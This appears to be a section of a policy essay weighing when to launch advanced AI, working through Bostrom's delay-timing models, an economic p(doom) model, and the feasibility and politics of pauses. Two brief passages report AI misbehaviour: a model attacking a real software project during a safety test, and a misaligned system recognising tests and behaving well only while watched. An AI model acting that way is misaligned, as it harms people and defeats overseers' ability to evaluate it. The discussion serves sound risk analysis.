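A government that expects alignment research to succeed still has to decide when to launch advanced AI. The earlier examples compared launching now with a delay of five years, but two years might be enough, or ten might be better. Every extra year gives researchers time to lower the catastrophe risk, but some people who die during that year might have been saved by advanced AI.

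Bostrom builds a series of mathematical models of this trade-off. He rejects the common comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of disease and old age. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient facing a risky operation.

His models assume a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The best delay can be much longer on an impersonal view, which also counts the interests of people who may exist later.

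### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with the simplest choice. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

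(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. He also said the 97% figure means only that life expectancy would rise at such a risk, not that the risk is acceptable. Even someone who cared only about life expectancy should rarely launch at a risk that high, because waiting for a safer launch is usually better.

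### The best launch date

In the next model, research lowers the risk by a steady percentage each year. It has four inputs:

- *p*₀ is the catastrophe risk if the launch happens today.
- *r* is the rate at which research lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
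- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.

If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of years a person has left is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The launch date that makes *E*(*t*) as large as possible is:

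*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula is easier to understand one year at a time. If the current risk is *p*, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Delaying AI is justified only if research lowers the risk each year by at least the annual chance of dying while waiting for a launch that would have succeeded, minus the small death rate that remains after success. At a risk of 50%, research would have to lower it by at least about 1.2 percentage points a year, or about 2.3% of its current level.

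| Yearly fall in a risk that starts at 50% | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When safety research progresses very slowly, each year of waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths. When it progresses very fast, most of the danger is gone within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest delay for a 50% risk is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

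The best delay also depends on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 13.8 years for a starting risk of 80%, but only eight months for a starting risk of 20%.

In this model, recalculating the best delay each year doesn't postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls in the meantime. One forum reader had worried that each calculation would give the same delay again. After one year at 10% progress, a 50% risk has become 45% and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years. Real governments may be less consistent. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who always intends to enter the cold water but keeps putting it off.

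### How many people would die while waiting

The model's death rate is too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The model assumes 2.5%. Bostrom chose that figure because a constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today will die decades from now, so a constant rate puts far too many deaths in the first few years. Over five years, almost a billion people die in the model, compared with about 310 million at the current rate.

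With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 20 years instead of 9.4. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best delay is between those two figures, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

The break-even probability for the five-year delay in the earlier example, which was 25%, also depends on the death rate. Using Bostrom's equation for life expectancy instead, it is about 45% with his death rate and 12% with the current one. The previous section's estimate of the chance that alignment is tractable was roughly 30% to 65%. At the current death rate, the delay is worthwhile across that whole range, but at Bostrom's it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 45%.

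### When nobody knows how fast research will go

Bostrom's formula requires a known rate of progress, which no government has. His paper does not cover the following case, but his equation is easy to extend to it. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. With probability *q*, research lowers it by 10% a year, and otherwise research never lowers it at all. If the government has to fix the launch date now, the best delay is:

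*t** = (1/*r*) × ln{*p*₀*q*(*m*₀ + *r*) / [*m*₀(1 − *p*₀(1 − *q*)) − *m*₁]}

| Chance that research makes progress | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 5.6 years | 17 years |
| 25% | 0.8 years | 12 years |
| Chance below which no delay is worthwhile | 22% | 6% |

Doubt about whether research will work shortens the best delay at both death rates. At Bostrom's rate, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910 if research makes progress, but lowers it to about 562 if it doesn't.

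A government would rarely have to fix the date so far ahead. It could delay AI for one year and extend the delay only if research was working, as in the earlier two-stage example. If a year was enough to tell whether it was working, a delay would be worth starting when the chance of progress was above about 7%, instead of 22%.

### Pausing once the system exists

Progress may also speed up or slow down. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, because they can then study the real thing and use it to help with their work. Once they have made the easiest improvements, progress slows. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now and a launch would carry a 50% risk:

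| Stage after the system is ready | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years and ends when the two fast stages end. If the starting risk is 80% or more, the best pause lasts 6.3 years and includes the third stage.

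Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it widely. Suppose the system would normally be five years away, the starting risk is 50%, and research lowers it by only 5% a year until the system exists. If developers could build it immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would still launch 3.7 years earlier than without any intervention. At a starting risk of 80%, they should not speed up.

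This advice depends on the early burst of progress, and there is some reason to expect one. Amodei has also found that more capable models are more useful for safety research. But the size of the burst is a guess, and building the system quickly would leave researchers less time to prepare for it.

The model also includes no danger before launch, which is harder to accept. Claude Mythos 5 was undergoing a safety test when it attacked a real software project in July 2026. A far more capable system could do serious damage while developers were still studying it. Developers would also need to be able to pause when the time came, and Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

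### Letting test results decide

In another model, the government doesn't know how dangerous the finished system is. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have lowered the risk by another 20%. Its chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

The average risk at the start is 50%. If progress follows the stages in the table above, the first test comes after about two months, when the average has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the government's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Fixing a launch date in advance would ignore the test results. The government does better with a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working after every possible series of results.

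With the best policy, the delay averages 1.4 years for systems that started with a 1% risk, 4.9 years for those that started at 50% and 8.9 years for those that started at 99%. Without tests, the government would have to delay them all by 3.9 years.

Across all seven risk levels, testing lengthens the average delay to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the third stage brings progress of 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both changes are improvements by Bostrom's measure, the second because the shorter delay means more people live to benefit.

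These tests are probably more reliable than real ones would be. In the model, a system that started with a 99% risk fails the first test about 79% of the time, but a capable misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If the three most dangerous kinds of system always passed, a pass on the first test would leave the average risk at about 41%, slightly higher than before the test. A government relying on such a policy would need tests that a deceptive system could not recognise, or evidence that didn't depend on the system's behaviour.

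### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The basic formula gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as a year now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3% per year. Forty expected years are then worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 are worth about 33. Success is therefore less than twice as good as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as good. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

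Superintelligence might also make life better. If each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the highest tolerable risk rises again, to about 72%.

The third adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin if heads doubled the rest of their life and tails killed them immediately. Bostrom uses studies from health economics to estimate the strength of this aversion, and in his main version doubling the amount of life makes it only about 67% more valuable.

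The next table adds these adjustments one at a time, for a risk that starts at 50% and a death rate of 2.5%.

| Yearly fall in risk | No adjustments | 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion also included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
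| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If research is fast, people with quite different values can agree on roughly when to launch. If it is very slow, the best delay ranges from nothing to 29 years depending on those values, so the formula gives a government little guidance unless people agree on them.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the basic formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom adds that the poor and the ill have less to lose from a failed launch, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier.

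Bostrom disagrees with the view that people who have reached 70 have already had a full life and gain little from more, which would put the interests of the young first and make the best delay much longer. He argues that old people now often live with illness and loneliness that superintelligence might cure. Even under current conditions, many value their remaining time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

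Ordinary medicine could also justify a longer pause by reducing deaths during it. Suppose it lowered the death rate to 0.07% a year as soon as the system was ready, without a launch. In the scenario with a 50% risk and several stages of progress, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. A forum reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. The objection is fair, since weaker AI systems might bring part of the advance without the launch of a superintelligent one.

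### Counting future generations

Bostrom was known for the impersonal view long before he wrote this paper. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a very long delay in technology could be justified if it made humanity more likely to survive. If humanity could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

On this view, deaths during a delay are still bad, but later generations can still enjoy the benefits of AI. The main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that weighs this risk against the risk from AI.

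The timing formula can give a rough answer if *m*₀ stands for the yearly chance of such a disaster. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and a successful launch would remove it, so that *m*₁ is zero. For a 50% risk of catastrophe from AI that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, assuming that progress never slows, which is unlikely. If the government is unsure whether research will work, some delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of progress is above about 1%.

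Even a small concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One forum reader asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk from launching AI now is 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves should wait eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

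Readers disagreed about how much people care about humanity's future. One pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as evidence that most people put themselves and their families first. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead and that any politician would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live.

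He is probably right about that, but people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care somewhat whether humanity goes extinct. In his models, a 50% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen half of humanity, even though the survivors in the second case could rebuild. Anyone who cares about that should want a longer delay than the person-affecting formula gives.

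### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that readers will take as an argument for rushing, while leaving himself able to reply to critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom states his assumptions in the paper's subtitle and again near the start, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. On the forum he defended examining one part of a complicated moral view at a time. But he presents surgery as the right comparison without repeating that the comparison depends on the person-affecting view. A heart patient risks only their own life, while launching the AI would also endanger people who had refused the risk, and their children.

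Haggstrom's second complaint is that the models measure how long and how well people live, not what they want. Many people want their children to grow up, or want humanity to continue, whether or not they live to see it. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly balances out, because young people worry about their parents just as parents worry about their children. This argument does not cover concern for people not yet born.

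Haggstrom also points out that the paper never mentions consent. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom told another reader that people can use an analysis of the consequences whoever makes the decision. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a favourable result would not give a developer permission to launch.

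Some forum readers thought Bostrom had left out the worst outcomes. A launch might leave most people alive but permanently at the mercy of whoever controlled the AI, which might be worse for them than dying. Others doubted that everyone would get the life-extending treatments. If only the rich got them, average life expectancy might rise very little, while everyone would still share the risk.

### Why some economists accept far less risk

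In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a well-meaning planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without advanced AI and could grow by 20% to 30% a year with it. They also assume that misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If humanity's consumption is *C*, measured so that life at a consumption of 1 is worth nothing, its value is:

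*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

The number *θ* is the planner's risk aversion. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes ln *C*, so every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. When *θ* is above 1, the value can never exceed 1/(*θ* − 1), no matter how rich people become. The table gives the results for a 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

| Risk aversion (*θ*) | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
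|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, apparently from misreading the proportion 0.0028 in the results table as a percentage. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of *θ* above 1, which they say most studies of individuals support. At those values, the planner should almost never accept the gamble.

The very low figures also depend on how rich people already are. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing (the zero-value level). With *θ* at 1.5, people that rich already enjoy more than 99% of the value that wealth could ever give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI. If they consumed only 10 times the zero-value level, the same equations would give a highest tolerable risk of about 20%, or about 5% with *θ* at 2. Nobody can measure the zero-value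 level precisely, so 0.28% is not a firm limit.

Bostrom's figures are so much higher partly because he counts extra years of life instead of extra wealth. A person who is already rich may gain little from more wealth but could gain a great deal from another thousand years of life. He reports that the economist Charles Jones (2024) found the same pattern in a model of AI and growth. The risk worth accepting depended heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, and it rose greatly if AI also lowered death rates.

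The two models also differ in what a catastrophe destroys. In Bostrom's model, people lose the 40 years they had left. In Growiec and Prettner's, humanity would otherwise have lasted forever, so extinction also destroys everything later generations would have had, though discounting reduces how much this counts.

Growiec and Prettner compare building advanced AI with not building it, but do not calculate the best delay. Still, a planner who would rather have no AI than accept a risk above 0.28% should wait at least until the risk falls to that level. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, this would take about 49 years.

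They also warn that the people who decide may be unusually willing to take risks. A few political leaders and company heads could launch a system at a risk most people would refuse, especially if they feared a rival would launch first.

Both approaches support spending more on safety research. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner should pay a great deal to reduce the risk even when *θ* is 1 or less. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, choosing the best launch date raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If extra funding could make the risk fall by 50% a year instead, life expectancy would rise to about 1,230 years, and the best delay would shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9.

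## Whether a delay would hold and be used well

A delay can fail even if alignment is tractable. A large country might withdraw after a year, developers might carry on in secret, or the delay might last its full five years without anyone paying for alignment research.

### Multiplying the chances

For the five-year delay in the running example to pay off, it has to hold, researchers have to use the time well, and alignment has to be tractable. Let *h* be the chance that the delay holds, and *u* the chance that a delay that holds brings enough research. If the delay costs 5 whether or not it works, the break-even probability that alignment is tractable is:

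5 / (20 × *h* × *u*)

The figure is the original 25% when both chances are 100%. It rises to 50% if the delay has a 50% chance of holding, and to 62.5% if the chance of enough research is also only 80%. That is close to the top of the previous estimate of 30% to 65%. That estimate was already for a well-funded delay of five years, so a government should not lower it again to allow for the delay collapsing.

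The break-even point also depends on how the delay fails. In the next table, the delay is assumed to have a 50% chance of holding, and enough research is assumed to get done if it holds.

| How the delay fails | Loss if it fails | Break-even chance that alignment is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Governments never agree to start it | 0 | 25% |
| It collapses after one year | 1 | 30% |
| It lasts five years but makes nobody safer | 5 | 50% |
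| It collapses after one year, and the race that follows raises the catastrophe risk from 30% to 40% | 11 | 80% |

Failed negotiations use up political effort but don't delay any medicines. A low chance of reaching an agreement is therefore a much weaker objection than a high chance that the agreement will collapse after it starts.

### When one event affects several chances

Multiplying the chance that the delay holds by *u* is correct only if *u* is the chance of enough research given that the delay holds. People often estimate the two chances separately, which gives the wrong answer if the same event affects both.

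Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI causes an alarming but limited accident before governments decide. After an accident, a delay would have an 80% chance of holding and a 90% chance of bringing enough research. Without one, the chances would be 20% and 30%. The averages are 50% and 60%, which multiply to 30%, but the real chance of getting both is higher:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 39%

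Research is most likely to happen in the cases where the delay holds. Using 39% instead of 30% lowers the break-even chance that alignment is tractable from 83% to 64%.

The government can do better still by waiting to see whether the accident happens. The break-even chance is only 35% after an accident, and no delay is worthwhile without one. This is a reason to prepare a delay and start it when there are warning signs, although the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself.

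An accident might also lower the chance that alignment is tractable. If that chance fell from 45% to 30%, the chance that everything would go right would be 22%, less than the 25% needed. But an accident would probably also make launching look more dangerous. If the starting risk rose from 30% to 45% and success still removed two-thirds of it, success would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points instead of 20. The delay would then need only a 17% chance of everything going right, so it would be worthwhile again.

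### The case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose expects a pause to make disaster more likely. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argues that alignment researchers need to see how a model misbehaves, try a correction and check the result. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI to study, and Belrose thinks their theoretical work achieved very little.

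This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023 because, as Amodei has argued, today's models give researchers much more to study. Even in 2023, Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could learn a huge amount from existing systems.

The objection will grow stronger the longer a delay lasts, because researchers will have less left to learn from the same models. A delay could also obstruct the research it was meant to help. Belrose considers alignment and capabilities research almost inseparable, and expects governments to make safety researchers seek approval for their experiments. A law could avoid this by exempting experiments on existing models, but developers might then use the exemption to improve them.

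### Stored-up progress

Belrose also fears that AI would advance suddenly when a pause ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. If governments banned large training runs but chips kept improving at that rate, the same money would buy four times as much computing power after five years and 16 times as much after ten. Developers could use all of it as soon as the ban ended, which would leave less time to notice and fix each new fault.

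Better algorithms could matter even more. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in computer vision about every nine months. At that rate, five years of unrestricted research would reduce it about a hundredfold. The estimate is very uncertain and may not apply to today's models, but it suggests that banning large training runs would leave much of the problem unsolved.

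Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover algorithms and hardware as well as training. Developers would end it by taking a small step forward that carried negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again. This would make a sudden jump less likely, but such a pause would be hard to get. One of Karnofsky's readers doubted that people would support a long ban that effectively dismantled companies like Nvidia, which designs AI chips.

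Belrose thinks even ending a delay gradually would only partly help, and that governments would probably manage it badly. A fixed schedule for raising the limit on training runs might make mismanagement less likely, because without one, governments would have to agree on each increase while developers pressed them to go faster.

### Moving the work elsewhere

A pause in only some countries could push AI development into the others. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to join foreign companies, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily to get ahead. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a weakly enforced pause would mainly slow them.

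Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to support a later one when it was needed. If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to those who gave them.

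These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, and a long list could still add up to a small risk. He also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative.

Belrose argues that a weak pause and a strong one would both be bad, because developers would easily evade a weak one and a strong one could lead to permanent tyranny under an all-powerful world government. These objections are compatible because they apply to different kinds of pause.

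In replies to readers, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. Anyone who accepts the second figure should reject the five-year delay even if it would work perfectly, because it could gain at most 2 points and would lose 5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is rather than about pauses themselves.

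The estimated chance of tyranny would also decide the matter. If permanent tyranny were as bad as a catastrophe, a 30% chance of it would outweigh the gain of 20 from a successful delay. But 30% seems too high for a five-year delay. A critic pointed out that controls on nuclear weapons had mostly worked without creating a world dictatorship.

Barnett has a better argument, which applies mainly to much longer pauses. As training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to build dangerous AI, so enforcement will have to reach further into ordinary life. He thinks a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state. A five-year pause would be much easier to enforce, as long as building the most advanced models still takes huge data centres that inspectors can find.

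### Who would do the delaying

Bostrom compares delays by a single developer, one government and many governments. He finds a delay by a single developer relatively attractive, because the developer that is ahead can use its lead for extra safety work without any new law or enforcement agency.

| Who delays | How long it might last | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | Months | It ends by itself when a rival catches up | The lead may be too short to be useful |
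| One government | Until the law changes | It can bind every developer in the country | Developers elsewhere carry on |
| Several governments, with inspections | Possibly years | It can cover the main rivals | It is hard to negotiate, and may be hard to end |

A single developer's delay may barely change when the world gets advanced AI. The main downside would then be that the developer loses its lead, which matters if the next company is less careful. If the next company is equally careful, the delay does little harm, though it may not help much either.

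In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky says he would probably welcome a US law against training runs above a certain size, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risks. He would favour it even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined, because it would show the world that the US took the danger seriously. He would oppose a pause based on executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn. He has very little confidence in either judgement, but lasting political support is plausibly more important than perfect enforcement at the start.

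Karnofsky also supported company policies that commit a developer to pausing if a model becomes dangerous before adequate protections are ready. People who disagree about today's risk may still agree on what would justify a pause. One reader wondered whether Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president had influenced his preference for these policies over an immediate pause. The suspicion is understandable and is another reason for outside review.

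Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if they were about equally advanced. Inspectors could check that both countries' biggest AI data centres were idle. Each government would have to concede much less than under a permanent treaty, and neither would have to give up its position for long.

The earlier two-stage plan also helps when a delay might collapse. Suppose the first year has an 80% chance of holding and, if it does, the next four have a 50% chance. A five-year commitment then has a 40% chance of holding, so it is worthwhile only if alignment is at least 62.5% likely to be tractable, assuming a delay that collapses has the same downsides as one that holds. If the countries instead agree to one year, learn during it whether alignment is tractable, and extend the delay only if it is, the required likelihood falls to about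 21%. It would be higher if the first year gave a less certain answer.

### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. Four of his examples show how differently they can go:

| Moratorium | What happened |
|---|---|
| Some experiments combining DNA from different organisms, 1974 | Scientists stopped voluntarily, then agreed in 1975 on safety rules that let most of the work resume |
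| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed, but they and Britain agreed to a partial ban in 1963 |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review process |
| Editing the genes of human embryos used to start a pregnancy | Many countries still forbid it, but a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 and later went to prison |

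The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in less than three years, though Barnett counts nuclear testing among the lasting bans. The moratorium had no agreed inspections, and the Soviet tests in 1961 included the largest bomb ever exploded. The 1963 treaty worked better, partly because countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away. It still allowed underground tests, and France and China, which had not joined, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

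Large AI data centres are fairly hard to hide, but a small team working on better algorithms is not. A treaty could therefore stop the biggest training runs more reliably than it could stop the research that makes smaller ones more powerful.

The DNA and virus moratoria ended once people agreed on rules for resuming the work, without proof that every experiment was harmless. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a temporary delay, but the scientists in 1975 could match laboratory precautions to the danger of each experiment. Developers don't yet know what precautions would be enough for superintelligence.

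A temporary measure can also become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of its plan to close every nuclear power plant. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He thinks governments would tend to keep extending a pause, because nobody could prove that a new system was safe and because progress built up during the pause would make ending it look dangerous.

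Agreeing in advance on an end date and conditions for extension would reduce this risk but not remove it, since a later government can change the law. The few historical cases don't give a reliable probability. Among the four in the table, only nuclear testing had military value comparable to that of advanced AI, and its first moratorium failed.

### The politics in late 2026

The major powers have not agreed to delay AI, but governments have begun to discuss some of the tools a delay would need. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. An earlier list, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), had six governments and ten companies. The United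 States, China, Google and Meta were on neither list.

Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training. The signatories also promised to develop common methods for evaluating models and to share information about serious incidents. But they did not agree on what level of danger would require a shutdown. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. That criticism is fair, but a delay would be easier to enforce if developers already had working shutdown mechanisms and governments already had shared tests.

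On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks. These methods could help inspectors enforce a delay, but neither article reports that he asked for one.

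The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September, President Trump brought executives together to sign an accord that relied mainly on self-regulation. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes it as "morally binding".

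Yet the US government has been willing to slow some AI work in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether they all did. It also reports that the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and electronic intelligence, occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

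Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They announced no pause and defended testing their models' abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they did restrict access to the work, and they plan to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027.

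This shows how quickly a government can approach a few companies about a specific danger. It is much weaker evidence that a broad delay would hold. New encryption standards that avoid these weaknesses already exist, so a pause in this work would give people time to finish a task they know how to do. Alignment has no such finished solution. A secret request also can't reassure a rival country, which would need a way to check that the work had stopped.

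Some treaty proposals go much further. The 2025 draft treaty discussed in the first section would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for a global ban with no fixed end date that would also cover research into better algorithms. A ban that broad would let less progress build up while it lasted, but it would be harder to enforce and more likely to become permanent.

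A five-year delay that both the United States and China accept looks unlikely to start soon. If they did agree to one with serious inspections, it might have a 50% to 70% chance of holding, and a 70% to 90% chance of producing enough research if it held. These figures are rough judgements, since no comparable agreement exists. Using them, and assuming the full loss from delaying occurs whatever the outcome, the chance that alignment is tractable would have to be between about 40% and 71% for the delay to break even. A one-year agreement that governments could extend would be easier to negotiate, and less would be lost if it collapsed.

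## What to do if alignment proves infeasible

A finding that alignment is infeasible would not settle what to do about AI. Doctors stop giving a treatment they judge futile, and an agency that gives up on a species spends the money elsewhere. With AI, some people would conclude that developers should launch now because delay is pointless, while others would conclude that nobody should build a system that can never be made safe.

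Refusing to build it is an option because the danger, unlike an illness, arises only if someone creates the system.

### When to launch and when to abstain

If research can't lower the risk, there is little reason to launch later rather than now, and the main choice is between launching now and never launching. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *S* the value of a successful launch and *N* the value of never launching, with a catastrophe worth 0. Launching is better only if:

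(1 − *p*) × *S* > *N*

The highest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − *N*/*S*. In the running example *S* is 100. Suppose *N* is 60, the value of a safe launch after a 40-year delay if each year of delay reduces that value by 1. The tolerable risk is then 40%. At a risk of 30%, launching is worth 70, which is more than *N*, so learning that alignment is hopeless is a reason to launch now. If the risk is 50%, launching is worth only 50, and it becomes a reason to abstain.

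*p* is the chance of catastrophe, not of misalignment, so someone might still choose to launch an AI they know they can't align. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so he would tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly be catastrophic, would put *p* close to 100%.

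People also disagree about *N*. In Bostrom's basic model *N* is about 3, so the tolerable risk is 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, *N* would be 67 and the tolerable risk would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the tolerable risk would rise to 67%. For Growiec and Prettner's planner, with risk aversion of 1.5, *N* is above 99.

Bostrom mentions a "corner case" where the risk is extremely high, research makes almost no progress, and the best choice under his model is never to launch. How high the risk must be for this to hold depends on which factors the model includes. The table shows his results with no research progress.

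| What the model counts | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch | Never |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | Launch | Never | Never | Never | Never |
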